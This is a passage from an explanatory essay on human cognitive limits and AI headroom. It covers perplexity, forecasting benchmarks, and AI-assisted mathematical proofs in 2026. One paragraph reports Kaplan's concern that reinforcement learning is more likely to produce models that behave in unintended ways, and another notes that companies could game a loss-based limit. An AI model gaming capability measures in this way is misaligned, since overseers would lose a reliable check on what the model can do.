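The left side is the cross-entropy. On the right, −Σ *p* log *p* is the entropy, the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect predictor. The other term, Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), measures how far the predictor falls short of a perfect one. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the predicted probabilities match the true ones.

Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the cross-entropy if cross-entropy is measured in bits, or *e* raised to that power if it is measured with natural logarithms, which AI developers usually prefer. The predictor who gives each drink a third has a perplexity of 3, because it is as uncertain as someone choosing among three equally likely options. The perfect predictor's perplexity is 2.83. Cross-entropy also measures compression. Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that it is the average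 number of bits per symbol a computer needs to store a text when it encodes the text using the predictor's probabilities.

A predictor's score is the sum of entropy and shortfall, so separating them requires knowing how predictable language really is. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon tried to estimate this by having people guess a text one letter at a time and counting the guesses each letter took. From guesses made with the previous 100 letters visible, he calculated that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, compared with almost 4.8 if all 26 letters and the space were equally likely. But a figure based on human guesses includes human shortfall, so English could be more predictable than Shannon's upper figure suggests. His lower figure isn't a guaranteed floor either, because it assumes that people tried the letters in the best possible order.

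A more recent method is to extrapolate from how the loss of language models falls as they grow to where it would level off. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind did this in 2022 and put the floor for their mixture of text at 1.69 per token, in natural logarithms. Other researchers later reanalysed the same data and got about 1.82. These estimates differ by about as much as DeepMind's best model still was from the floor.

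### People against small language models

People and machines can be compared without knowing the entropy floor. If both predict the same text from the same preceding words, the floor is the same for both, so any difference in their scores comes from their shortfalls. A person who scores worse than a program therefore has a shortfall at least as big as the gap between their scores.

For a while people seemed to be ahead of language models. A 2020 presentation gave humans a perplexity of about 12 and GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time, 20.5. To get the human figure, researchers took a curve relating the quality of weak language models' sentences to their perplexity and extended it far beyond their data to human quality. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues rejected this figure in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022) and ran two experiments.

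In one experiment, 60 people read random passages from the web, guessing the most likely next token, seeing the right answer and then moving on to the next one. They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same passages. A model with 125 million parameters, small even then, beat every player. Practice made little difference. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, were right between 26% and 32% of the time. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole words, so some of it came from the awkward way models divide text into tokens.

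Language models are trained to give a probability to each of about 50,000 tokens, not just to name the most likely one. No person could do that, but we can work out the probability that a person gives to the right token from how likely they think each alternative is relative to it. In the café, someone who thinks that coffee and water are each half as likely as tea must put tea at 1 / (1 + ½ + ½), or 50%. So Shlegeris and colleagues showed 54 people a passage with two possible next tokens, the real one and one that a small model had generated, and asked how likely each was to be the real one. They then used the small model's probabilities to estimate the total of these relative likelihoods over the whole vocabulary from a few comparisons per passage.

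By this estimate, too, people did worse than GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. This result is less reliable because the experiment covered only 120 passages, participants had to choose from 11 fixed percentages, and some found the scoring confusing. Cross-entropy penalizes overconfidence severely, so a person with a good sense of language but a poor sense of percentages would score badly. The guessing experiment avoids that problem, and its result agrees with that of a podcast transcript study that Shlegeris and colleagues cite. In that study, the combined guesses of 50 people were right 28% of the time, and GPT-2's guesses were right 36% of the time.

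These models wrote much worse than people did. To write well, a person needs only one good continuation and doesn't have to know, as a predictor does, how probable all the others are, including the clumsy ones. Remembering a vast number of names and stock phrases also helps in predicting web text. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) raises the same concern about stored knowledge and adds that a system can guess tokens better than people and still plan poorly. So people are clearly far from optimal at this task, partly because they have little use for it.

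### OpenAI's loss record

Later models predicted words much better than human guessers, and the comparison became much less interesting. The more important question now is whether the models are approaching the lowest possible loss. The best evidence so far was published on 22 November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on a sample of OpenAI's own code that the models had not trained on.

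GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that first produced groundbreaking results in mathematics about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). In natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37% (the geometric mean), and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, which corresponds to a probability of about 50%.

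Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. We would expect a predictor close to its floor to slow down instead. But the faster rate can't last, because it would take the loss from 0.76 to zero in about five years, and a loss of zero would mean predicting every token of new code with certainty. The floor for OpenAI's code is somewhere between zero and the lowest loss so far, but we can't tell where from the record.

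There are also doubts about the acceleration itself. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI's admission that the test sample is small. Developers have also changed how they divide text into tokens, which alters the score. But thezvi doubts that the acceleration is an artefact, and points out that before it, the loss barely moved in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, although the later model was far more capable.

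On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied to Pachocki's proposal that AI companies use loss to set common limits on their models. His main objection, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), was that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks and are rewarded for good results. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan used, which pair OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability.

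| OpenAI model | Loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 is much more capable. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than all three but scores lower than o1 and o3. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss, which measures its prediction error, gives a lower bound on its abilities but no upper bound.

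His other two objections are about how companies would respond to a limit. They could change their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as able, at almost no cost, as the Chinese news site Phoenix reports in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Or they could rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives an extreme example of how loss can fail to reflect ability. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur in text, yet it could be brilliant in every other way.

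Ivanov also estimated how much progress happens without better prediction. Across 19 publicly released models, ability scores at a fixed loss rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best such models overall. That is about half the rate, with a plausible range from a third to three-quarters. The result held whether he measured loss on code or on web pages, which counts against the suspicion that OpenAI's curve reflects only a growing emphasis on code.

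### Does guessing words take thought?

Pachocki thinks the intelligence in these systems comes from prediction, and that other methods mostly harness it. There is a good argument for this. A model best predicts what follows "47 × 68 =" in texts it has never seen if it can multiply, and best predicts the next line of a working program if it can infer what the program is for. Training on prediction rewards any ability that helps with guessing, and nearly every human ability leaves some trace in text.

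However, average loss gives very little weight to the hard cases. Suppose that one token in 10,000 depends on real reasoning, and that a model raises the probability it gives the right answer on those tokens from 1% to 99%. Its loss on them falls by the natural logarithm of 99, about 4.6, so its average loss falls by only 0.00046. The average loss of OpenAI's models fell nearly fifty times as much in a typical year before 2026. A model could therefore learn to reason without any visible change in its average loss, and a large fall could come from learning patterns of style, such as which adjectives journalists prefer.

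This helps to explain how people could be worse than GPT-2 at predicting words and still be far better at thinking. People have room to improve at word prediction, but this only weakly supports the argument from limits, which requires the improvement to matter for something else. It is more relevant that training machines to predict text, and then training them further, has produced systems that do well at many other tasks.

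### Scoring a forecast

Forecasts of events don't have this problem, because governments and investors want them for their own sake. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Take an event with a true chance of 70%. A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.3², or 0.09, if it happens, and 0.7², or 0.49, if it doesn't. The average is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A forecaster who says 60% averages 0.22, and one who says 50% averages 0.25. For a true chance *p* and a forecast *q*, the average score is

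*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²,

which again splits into unavoidable uncertainty and the forecaster's own shortfall.

On such questions, a forecaster who knows everything that can be known scores on average only 0.04 better than one who knows nothing, and luck easily hides differences of that size. The forecasters who say 60% and 70% differ by only 0.01 on average, while the difference on a single question varies by about 0.09 either way. Telling them apart with reasonable confidence would take well over 300 independent questions.

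### Models against expert forecasters

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think there are relatively few real-world tasks in which human limitations hold people back as badly as they do in chess. In many other areas, they argue, chance produces a high "irreducible error", and "human performance is essentially near that limit". They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. Scott Alexander, who disagrees with them about most things, could find no decisive refutation of this prediction when he wrote *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026).

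It is a good prediction because events can prove it wrong. The main test so far is ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's continuing contest between AI systems and superforecasters, people who have excelled in earlier forecasting tournaments. It uses questions whose answers nobody yet knows. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that superforecasters were clearly ahead in late 2025, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model (lower is better). A later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap at 0.017, about a year's progress for the models, and extrapolated that they would draw level in November 2026.

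AI systems seem to have reached that level sooner. In July 2026 the institute reported, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, uses one set of models to break a question into parts and search for news, then combines the forecasts of several others. It even ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms, which often concern one-off events and where looking up data is less of an advantage.

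"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weak claim when scores are this noisy. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi AI, so the data showed no sign of a difference. It was about 0.15 for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, which could also happen if they were slightly worse than the superforecasters.

The human side of the comparison is weaker still, because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and the new systems answered different questions. The institute adjusts the scores for difficulty, but admits that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment, the superforecasters' own firm, complains in *Not So Fast* that improving machines are being compared with human scores from 2024. Some of its forecasters add, in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, that with new AI entries every two weeks, one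 would eventually beat the human score by chance. The firm has an obvious interest in the result, but both points are sound. According to its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, superforecasters still led the nearest AI system on market questions in April, by 80.3 to 75.8 on a scale where higher is better.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found a more serious problem with ForecastBench's market questions. The benchmark gives forecasters the current market price, which is itself a good estimate of the probability. Of the 527 forecasters it had tested by August, 442 scored worse than that price, and none reliably beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. The two that came closest were Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median, and copying the price would have done about as well as either. A tie between people and machines on these questions may therefore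 show only that both stayed close to the market price.

Live tournaments avoid the frozen baseline but have too few questions. The Metaculus Cup, run by a forecasting website, asks about fifty per season. In the spring of 2026, people took the first two places and an AI system called Preseen came third. Partway through the summer cup, Preseen was fortieth, and only two of the people from the spring top ten were in the top ten again. Alexander calls the contest between people and AI a statistical dead heat, which seems right, though with so few questions a moderate difference in skill could easily go unnoticed. Metaculus's other comparisons suggested that in July the best AI systems were still somewhat behind its professional forecasters.

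Alexander also met a founder who said his AI system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Some of that may be luck, and people with failed systems have less reason to talk about them. Even if it was all skill, the system's judgement may be no better than that of the best people. A program can check hundreds of markets a week for obvious mispricing, far more than a person who needs hours for each one.

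None of this refutes Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that machines would not meaningfully outperform trained people, since a tie is consistent with it. The prediction fits less well with the models' steady improvement, which so far shows no sign of slowing near the human level. Alexander expects the next two years to show whether the systems level off, which would mean the human level may be special, or keep improving, which would mean it isn't.

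### Unpredictable with which information?

Levelling off would be harder to interpret than Alexander suggests, because the best possible score depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose again that a group of events each has a 70% chance, as far as anyone can tell, so that the best possible score is 0.21. Now someone notices a clue that divides the group in half. Events in one half happen 90% of the time, and those in the other half 50% of the time. The best possible scores for the two halves are 0.09 and 0.25, which average 0.17. Some of the error that looked irreducible was therefore due to not knowing the clue.

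Much of forecasting skill consists of finding such clues. A forecaster who reads every local newspaper in a country before its election, or who sees what a change in diesel prices implies for a government, can reach a lower error than one who relies on the polls. If people and machines level off at the same score, they may have reached the limit of what can be known, or they may be relying on the same articles and market prices.

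Past experience is a reason to doubt that people are at the limit. The best participants in forecasting tournaments saw much further ahead than the others, although the earlier poor record of political experts could have suggested that politics was unpredictable. Professional Go players had also stopped improving well short of perfect play.

Some of the uncertainty comes from the world rather than the forecaster. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* cites the originator of the "butterfly effect", who concluded that precise weather forecasts very far ahead are impossible. Within that limit, better measurements and faster computers have extended the useful range of weather forecasts by roughly a day per decade. Political forecasting probably has a similar limit, which is much closer for some questions than for others, and nobody has worked out where it lies.

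Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about elections, their conclusion wouldn't extend to intelligence in general. Two equally able forecasters should get similar scores, but so should two forecasters of very different ability if the outcomes are mostly chance, just as a genius and a child do equally well at guessing coin tosses.

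## Mathematics: from touching spheres to the Riemann hypothesis

Luck affects every forecast, but not whether a proof is correct. Mathematicians have also worked on some problems for centuries, so lack of effort can't explain why they failed to solve them. In 2025 and 2026, AI systems improved on the best known arrangements of spheres in many dimensions and played a large part in proving two famous conjectures. These results help show which human limits, if any, had held people back.

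### How many spheres can touch one

Six coins fit around a seventh coin of the same size so that all six touch it. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. It is 6 in the plane and 12 in ordinary space. In 1694, Isaac Newton and David Gregory discussed whether a thirteenth sphere would fit. Thirteen looks possible because twelve spheres have enough room to roll around on the central one, and nobody proved it impossible until 1953.

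The question makes sense in any number of dimensions. If all the spheres have radius 1, each touching sphere has its centre 2 units from the middle, at a point 2*x*, where *x* is a vector of length 1. Two touching spheres don't overlap if their centres, 2*x* and 2*y*, are at least 2 units apart. The squared distance between them is 8 − 8⟨*x*, *y*⟩, where ⟨*x*, *y*⟩ is the inner product, found by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. That distance is at least 2 exactly when

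⟨*x*, *y*⟩ ≤ ½,

or in other words when the two directions are at least 60° apart. The kissing number is therefore the largest number of unit vectors for which every pair meets this condition. Mathematicians know its exact value in only six dimensions, according to Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions*.

| Dimensions | Kissing number |
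|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 4 | 24 |
| 8 | 240 |
| 24 | 196,560 |

People's inability to picture higher dimensions is not the main obstacle, because mathematicians solved some higher dimensions before lower ones. They settled 8 and 24 dimensions in 1979, decades before they settled four, and five is still open (the answer is somewhere between 40 and 44). Three dimensions, which everyone can picture, took more than 250 years.

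The answer for eight dimensions shows how people worked without a picture. The 240 directions come from two sets of vectors. The first contains all 112 vectors with two coordinates equal to 1 or −1 and the rest 0. The second contains all 128 vectors whose coordinates are each ½ or −½, with an even number of minus signs. Every vector has squared length 2, and no two have an inner product above 1, which is the same condition as before at a different scale.

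To show that 241 is impossible, Andrew Odlyzko and Neil Sloane, and independently Vladimir Levenshtein, used a polynomial in one variable:

*f*(*t*) = (*t* + 1)(*t* + ½)² *t*² (*t* − ½).

Suppose we have *N* unit vectors and add up *f*(⟨*x*, *y*⟩) over all *N*² ordered pairs, including each vector with itself. A vector's inner product with itself is 1, and *f*(1) = 9/4. Every other inner product lies between −1 and ½, where *f* is never positive, so the total is at most 9*N*/4. A general theorem about spheres implies that, for this polynomial, the average over all pairs is at least the average for random directions, which is 3/320 in eight dimensions. The total is therefore at least 3*N*²/320. Together, these bounds give *N* ≤ 240.

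You can follow this argument without imagining an eight-dimensional sphere. The same method with another polynomial gives 196,560 in 24 dimensions. In most other dimensions, it gives an upper bound well above the number of spheres in the best known arrangement, and the problem stays open.

The related problem of filling all of space with spheres as densely as possible has a similar history. Johannes Kepler guessed the three-dimensional answer in 1611, and Thomas Hales needed enormous computer calculations to prove it in 1998. Maryna Viazovska proved the eight-dimensional answer in 2016 in a short paper, and she and four colleagues soon did the same for 24 dimensions. These mathematicians replaced the geometry with algebra and analysis, so they didn't need the kind of skill people can gain by training on particular four-dimensional tasks.

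### Raising the records

In the other dimensions, researchers try to find bigger arrangements, and machines have done well at this. In 11 dimensions, the mathematician Mikhail Ganzhinov found an arrangement of 592 spheres in 2022 by looking for highly symmetric sets of points. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite programs and keep the ones that score best, had found 593. AI agents on a platform called EinsteinArena later raised the figure to 604. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the agents' ability to inspect and build on each other's partial results. The best proven upper limit is 868, so it is unclear how close 604 is to the true maximum.

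*Finding Kissing Numbers with Game-theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Tao and colleagues, 2025) raised the records in every dimension from 25 to 31. These records start from the 196,560 spheres in 24 dimensions. With a 25th dimension, one sphere can be replaced with two, one shifted up along the new direction and one shifted down. If the old sphere lay in direction *x*, the new ones lie in directions ((√3/2)*x*, ½) and ((√3/2)*x*, −½), and their inner product is ¾ − ¼ = ½, the maximum allowed. If two different spheres had inner product *c*, their upward copies have inner product ¾*c* + ¼, so both can be replaced this way only if *c* is at most ⅓. The problem is then to find as many of the 196,560 spheres as possible such that every pair has an inner product of at most ⅓.

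Earlier researchers had found a set of 488. The new system, PackingStar, found 496, which raised the record in 25 dimensions from 197,048 to 197,056. In 31 dimensions it added 5,476 spheres, a gain of about 2.4%. PackingStar plays a two-player cooperative game on the table of inner products, without using coordinates. One player adds a sphere by filling in a new row and column, the other deletes rows and columns that look unpromising, and both earn more reward for a bigger final table. Human mathematicians constructed a record arrangement for a related problem in 18 dimensions using building blocks that PackingStar had found.

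In September 2026, Qiushi Engine, a team of AI agents at Zhejiang University, raised the record for touching spheres in nineteen of the dimensions between 25 and 55. In 25 dimensions, others had already reached 197,579 spheres, and the arrangement seemed full. Qiushi Engine made room for one more by shifting a layer of 552 spheres together, keeping the distances within the layer the same, and making two smaller changes elsewhere. A search that moves one sphere at a time would be unlikely to find this, because each sphere's neighbours hold it in place.

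A gain of one sphere in almost 200,000 is tiny. The largest of the nineteen gains was just under 1%, and 13 were below 0.05%. Lin (2026), in *New Lower Bounds for Kissing Numbers in Dimensions 32–35 and 37–39*, had already beaten seven of the nineteen records by 22 October.

| Dimensions | Before | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 197,579 | 197,580 | no change reported |
| 32 | 346,944 | 347,584 | 352,320 |
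| 38 | 591,612 | 591,900 | 605,322 |
| 39 | 756,116 | 763,668 | 768,916 |
| 55 | 53,299,730 | 53,301,140 | no change reported |

In 38 dimensions, Qiushi Engine noticed that an existing arrangement had an empty region, and that points from a particular shell of a 24-dimensional lattice would automatically be compatible with everything already there. It added 144 opposite pairs of these points. Lin restated the question as choosing as many as possible from about 8.4 million candidate pairs, where each candidate rules out 11,178 others. Picking compatible pairs more or less at random yields about 5,300. Lin reached 6,855 with a standard search method, so Qiushi Engine had a good idea but used only a small part of it. Lin's searches in seven different dimensions took about a day and a half in total on four servers and a laptop.

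In the other six dimensions, Lin put better codes into a construction that three mathematicians had published in 1998. Human ideas remained useful for decades in these cases, but people could not try enough combinations. That is a limit of the unaided brain, though mathematicians were using computers to get around it long before they had AI.

We also can't tell from these records how much improvement is still possible. The best proven upper limit in 38 dimensions is about 26.5 million, nearly 44 times Lin's figure. Most mathematicians would guess that this limit is far too high, but nobody knows by how much.

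### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The problem dates from 1859 and had become the most famous open one in mathematics. The zeta function starts from the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

and extends to complex numbers for which this sum has no finite value. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part ½.

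These zeros determine how evenly the primes are spread. The usual estimate for the number of primes up to *x* is the sum of 1/ln *n* for every whole number *n* from 2 to *x*. There are 37,607,912,018 primes up to a trillion, and the estimate is about 38,000 too high. Before the proof, nobody could rule out a far worse error for much larger numbers. The hypothesis guarantees that, beyond small values of *x*, the error never exceeds about (√*x* × ln *x*) / (8π). For a trillion, that is about 1.1 million, or 0.003% of the total.

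*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) explains that the proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. This gives, for example, similar guarantees for the primes ending in each of the digits 1, 3, 7 and 9.

Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A checker can confirm that the code proves some statement, but people have to make sure that the statement is the right one. This was fairly easy because experts had already written and vetted a definition of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers compared the proof's statement with Mathlib's using two independent tools, compiled the code dozens of times, and ran the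 proof through several checkers written by different people. Two of these checkers come with a proof that they can't accept a false argument if standard set theory is sound. The communities certified the result the day after its release. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that one of the checkers accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes.

### What Alpöge and Claude each did

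In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Alpöge's timeline of the work runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. Alpöge had prepared for the problem since he was a student. By his account, he saw that two quite different ideas from a simplified version of the problem might be combined, and he steered the work to a setting where they could apply to the full problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

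He gave an example from a version of the Riemann hypothesis that mathematicians had proved long ago for a different number system, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. One proof, due to Sergei Stepanov, counts points by building a function that has a zero of high multiplicity at each of them (the polynomial *t*³, for instance, has a zero of multiplicity three at *t* = 0). A function of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counted with multiplicity. If each of *N* points is a zero of multiplicity *m*, then *N* × *m* ≤ *D*, so *N* is at most *D*/*m*, and a higher multiplicity gives a tighter limit.

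Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of multiplicity. Alpöge and Claude imitated it with a chain of theta lifts, a standard technique for turning one highly symmetric function into another. Each link in the chain stands in for one more unit of multiplicity. For a weighted count of primes up to *X*, Claude suggested using √*X* links, or a thousand links for the primes up to a million. Alpöge thought that this suggestion alone would astound other mathematicians, and said that there were tens like it. He has also admitted that he knew little about the branch of the theory where the argument ended up.

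Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that current AI could not have produced the proof alone, and that the proof depended on Lean and on a library that hundreds of people had spent years building. He compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory at chess, which he sees as a success of brute force with few uses elsewhere. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compares it instead to AlphaGo's move 37.

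Marcus is right that Alpöge mattered a great deal, since nobody has reported that Claude found the starting ideas or chose the route by itself. He is also right that very few fields have anything like Lean. When software can reliably check each step, a system can try many doubtful ideas with little effort, whereas a biologist has to run an experiment. But the Deep Blue comparison doesn't fit Alpöge's account, because the kind of enumeration Deep Blue did could not produce a proposal to use √*X* theta lifts.

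The proof's length makes it look more like brute force than it was. Marcus's figure of 250,000 pages is the length of a written version that Alpöge considered unreadable and chose not to release. Three days after Marcus's article, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original. Their more readable edition has only 300,000 lines. Rubinstein ran the short edition through six checkers, and all accepted it.

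Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil publicised a draft proof of more than 900 pages that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. If the proof turned out to be correct, the Riemann hypothesis would be poor evidence that anything is beyond human reach, but that doesn't look likely so far. Masullo says the manuscript is far from ready. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a post on the number theorist Frank Calegari's blog, Persiflage (2026) mentions rumours from about 2017 that Masullo had claimed several other famous results.

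### VP ≠ VNP

The next proof came with much less human help. On 23 November, the day after Marcus wrote that AI couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis alone, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. Anthropic says that an internal version of Claude discovered the result, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean, while the company's researchers helped improve the presentation (Faisal, 2026, *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*). Claude is the paper's only named author.

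The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger tables, the permanent is the sum of all the products that can be made by multiplying one number from each row, with no two from the same column. The determinant is the same sum with a minus sign on half of the products.

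A 30 by 30 table has about 2.7 × 10³² such products. The minus signs allow so much cancellation that a computer can find the determinant in roughly ten thousand multiplications. The best known method for the permanent needs tens of billions of steps, and that number roughly doubles with each extra row and column. Valiant conjectured that no fast method exists. In his terms, VP contains the formulas that a computer can evaluate using a number of additions and multiplications that grows no faster than some fixed power of the table's size. VNP contains formulas that add up enormous numbers of easy cases, as the permanent does. The proof shows that VP and VNP differ.

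For more than forty years, nobody had proved that computing the permanent of an *m* by *m* table needs more than about *m*² log *m* operations, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). A new proof shows that the number of operations eventually outgrows every power of *m*. It also covers number systems in which 1 + 1 = 0. Because plus and minus are the same in those systems, the permanent equals the determinant, which is easy to compute, so the proof has to use another formula.

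OpenAI released its own proof, with about 440,000 lines of Lean, 3 hours and 47 minutes after Anthropic. 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that the two proofs share some ideas but differ at several key steps. According to the same article, Tom Gur, a computer scientist at Cambridge, thinks the advance goes far beyond mathematicians' earlier techniques.

Neither proof settles the better-known question of whether P equals NP, that is, whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains why. The new result is about procedures that only add and multiply and must work for any numbers. An ordinary computer only has to handle 0s and 1s and can use any method that works, so it might have shortcuts that the proof doesn't rule out.

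### Speed, breadth, persistence or new ideas

Speed played a part. If all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof date from the six weeks in Alpöge's timeline, Claude wrote about 400,000 lines a day. Mathlib has a little over two million lines in total. But most of the lines Claude wrote turned out to be unnecessary. Speed alone also doesn't fully explain the result, since thousands of mathematicians working over 167 years had plenty of time between them.

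Breadth of knowledge explains more. Alpöge started the argument with ideas from parts of number theory that he knew well, and finished it in one that he didn't. A person would normally spend a year or two learning the new subject, or look for an interested colleague who knew it and could understand the first half of the argument well enough to see what was missing. Claude knew both halves. People are limited to a few specialities because of how quickly they learn and how long they live, not because of any law of mathematics. This makes breadth a better example for the argument from limits than the inability to picture four dimensions.

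Persistence is harder to assess because companies mostly publish their successes. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October 2026. Nobody outside the company knows how many problems its models tried and failed to solve. A mathematician who spends five years on an idea that leads nowhere may lose their career, so people sensibly avoid ideas with a one per cent chance of working. A company can let a model try thousands of such ideas, which is probably the main reason for the kissing-number records.

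The evidence for new ideas is stronger for VP ≠ VNP than for the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had been stuck at nearly the same bound since before most of today's researchers were born, which suggests that existing methods weren't enough. Two companies' models then improved on it using partly different approaches. For the Riemann hypothesis, Marcus saw no new techniques, Alpöge saw many, and Williams thinks the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to tell whether it has any. Alpöge is the only one of the three who worked on the proof, but he also has the most reason to be impressed by it.

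Working memory probably matters too, though only indirectly. People have to turn a long argument into familiar chunks before they can use it, which takes years of study. A model with much of the literature available at once can combine results from distant fields without first building the same chunks. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the effect of working memory would be hard to separate from the effect of simply knowing more.

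Mathematics, unlike Go, has no rating scale for measuring how far ahead the machines are. People might have proved both conjectures eventually, so the proofs mainly show that mathematicians working with AI, or AI working almost alone, proved them sooner, and we can only guess how much sooner. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, and a week before the announcement forecasters on Metaculus expected one in about 2035. These errors mostly show that experts had little idea how much room there was for improvement.

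### Solving and understanding

In September 2026, two months before these proofs, 25 Fields medallists, including Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected to AI companies using famous problems as benchmarks. In their view, solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding.

A solved problem used to be a reliable sign that somebody understood something new, because a person could hardly prove a deep theorem without understanding why it was true. Persiflage points out that a proof and its author's understanding are now quite different things. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying of the Riemann hypothesis, "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems.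 The draft of 22 November runs to 265 pages and still rests on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove.

If the medallists are right, these proofs are strong evidence of headroom in finding proofs but weak evidence of headroom in understanding mathematics. That restriction is fair, but it only slightly weakens the argument from limits. Legg and Hutter define intelligence in terms of achieving goals, and people had badly wanted these two proofs. Buzzard's remark is also about what people understand, not what Claude understands. Nobody has a good way to measure Claude's understanding, although cutting the proof to less than a hundredth of its length in five days must have required finding a great deal of structure in it.

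Tao wants mathematicians to put more effort into digesting proofs, until each theorem has been "given its right proof rather than its first proof", a phrase McBurnett also quotes. AI systems may be good at that too. Go players learned from the programs to play better in new positions, and a similar practical test for mathematicians would be whether they can use the ideas in these proofs to solve other problems by themselves. If they can, the proofs contained something that people could understand but had missed.

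## Why the brain has these limits, and whether they are defects

A machine can outdo people by escaping a human limit only if the limit comes from how the brain is built. The slowness of nerve signals clearly does. Other limits may be drawbacks of something useful, in which case a machine would have to accept the same drawbacks or find a way to get the same benefit with smaller ones.

### Slow parts on a small energy budget

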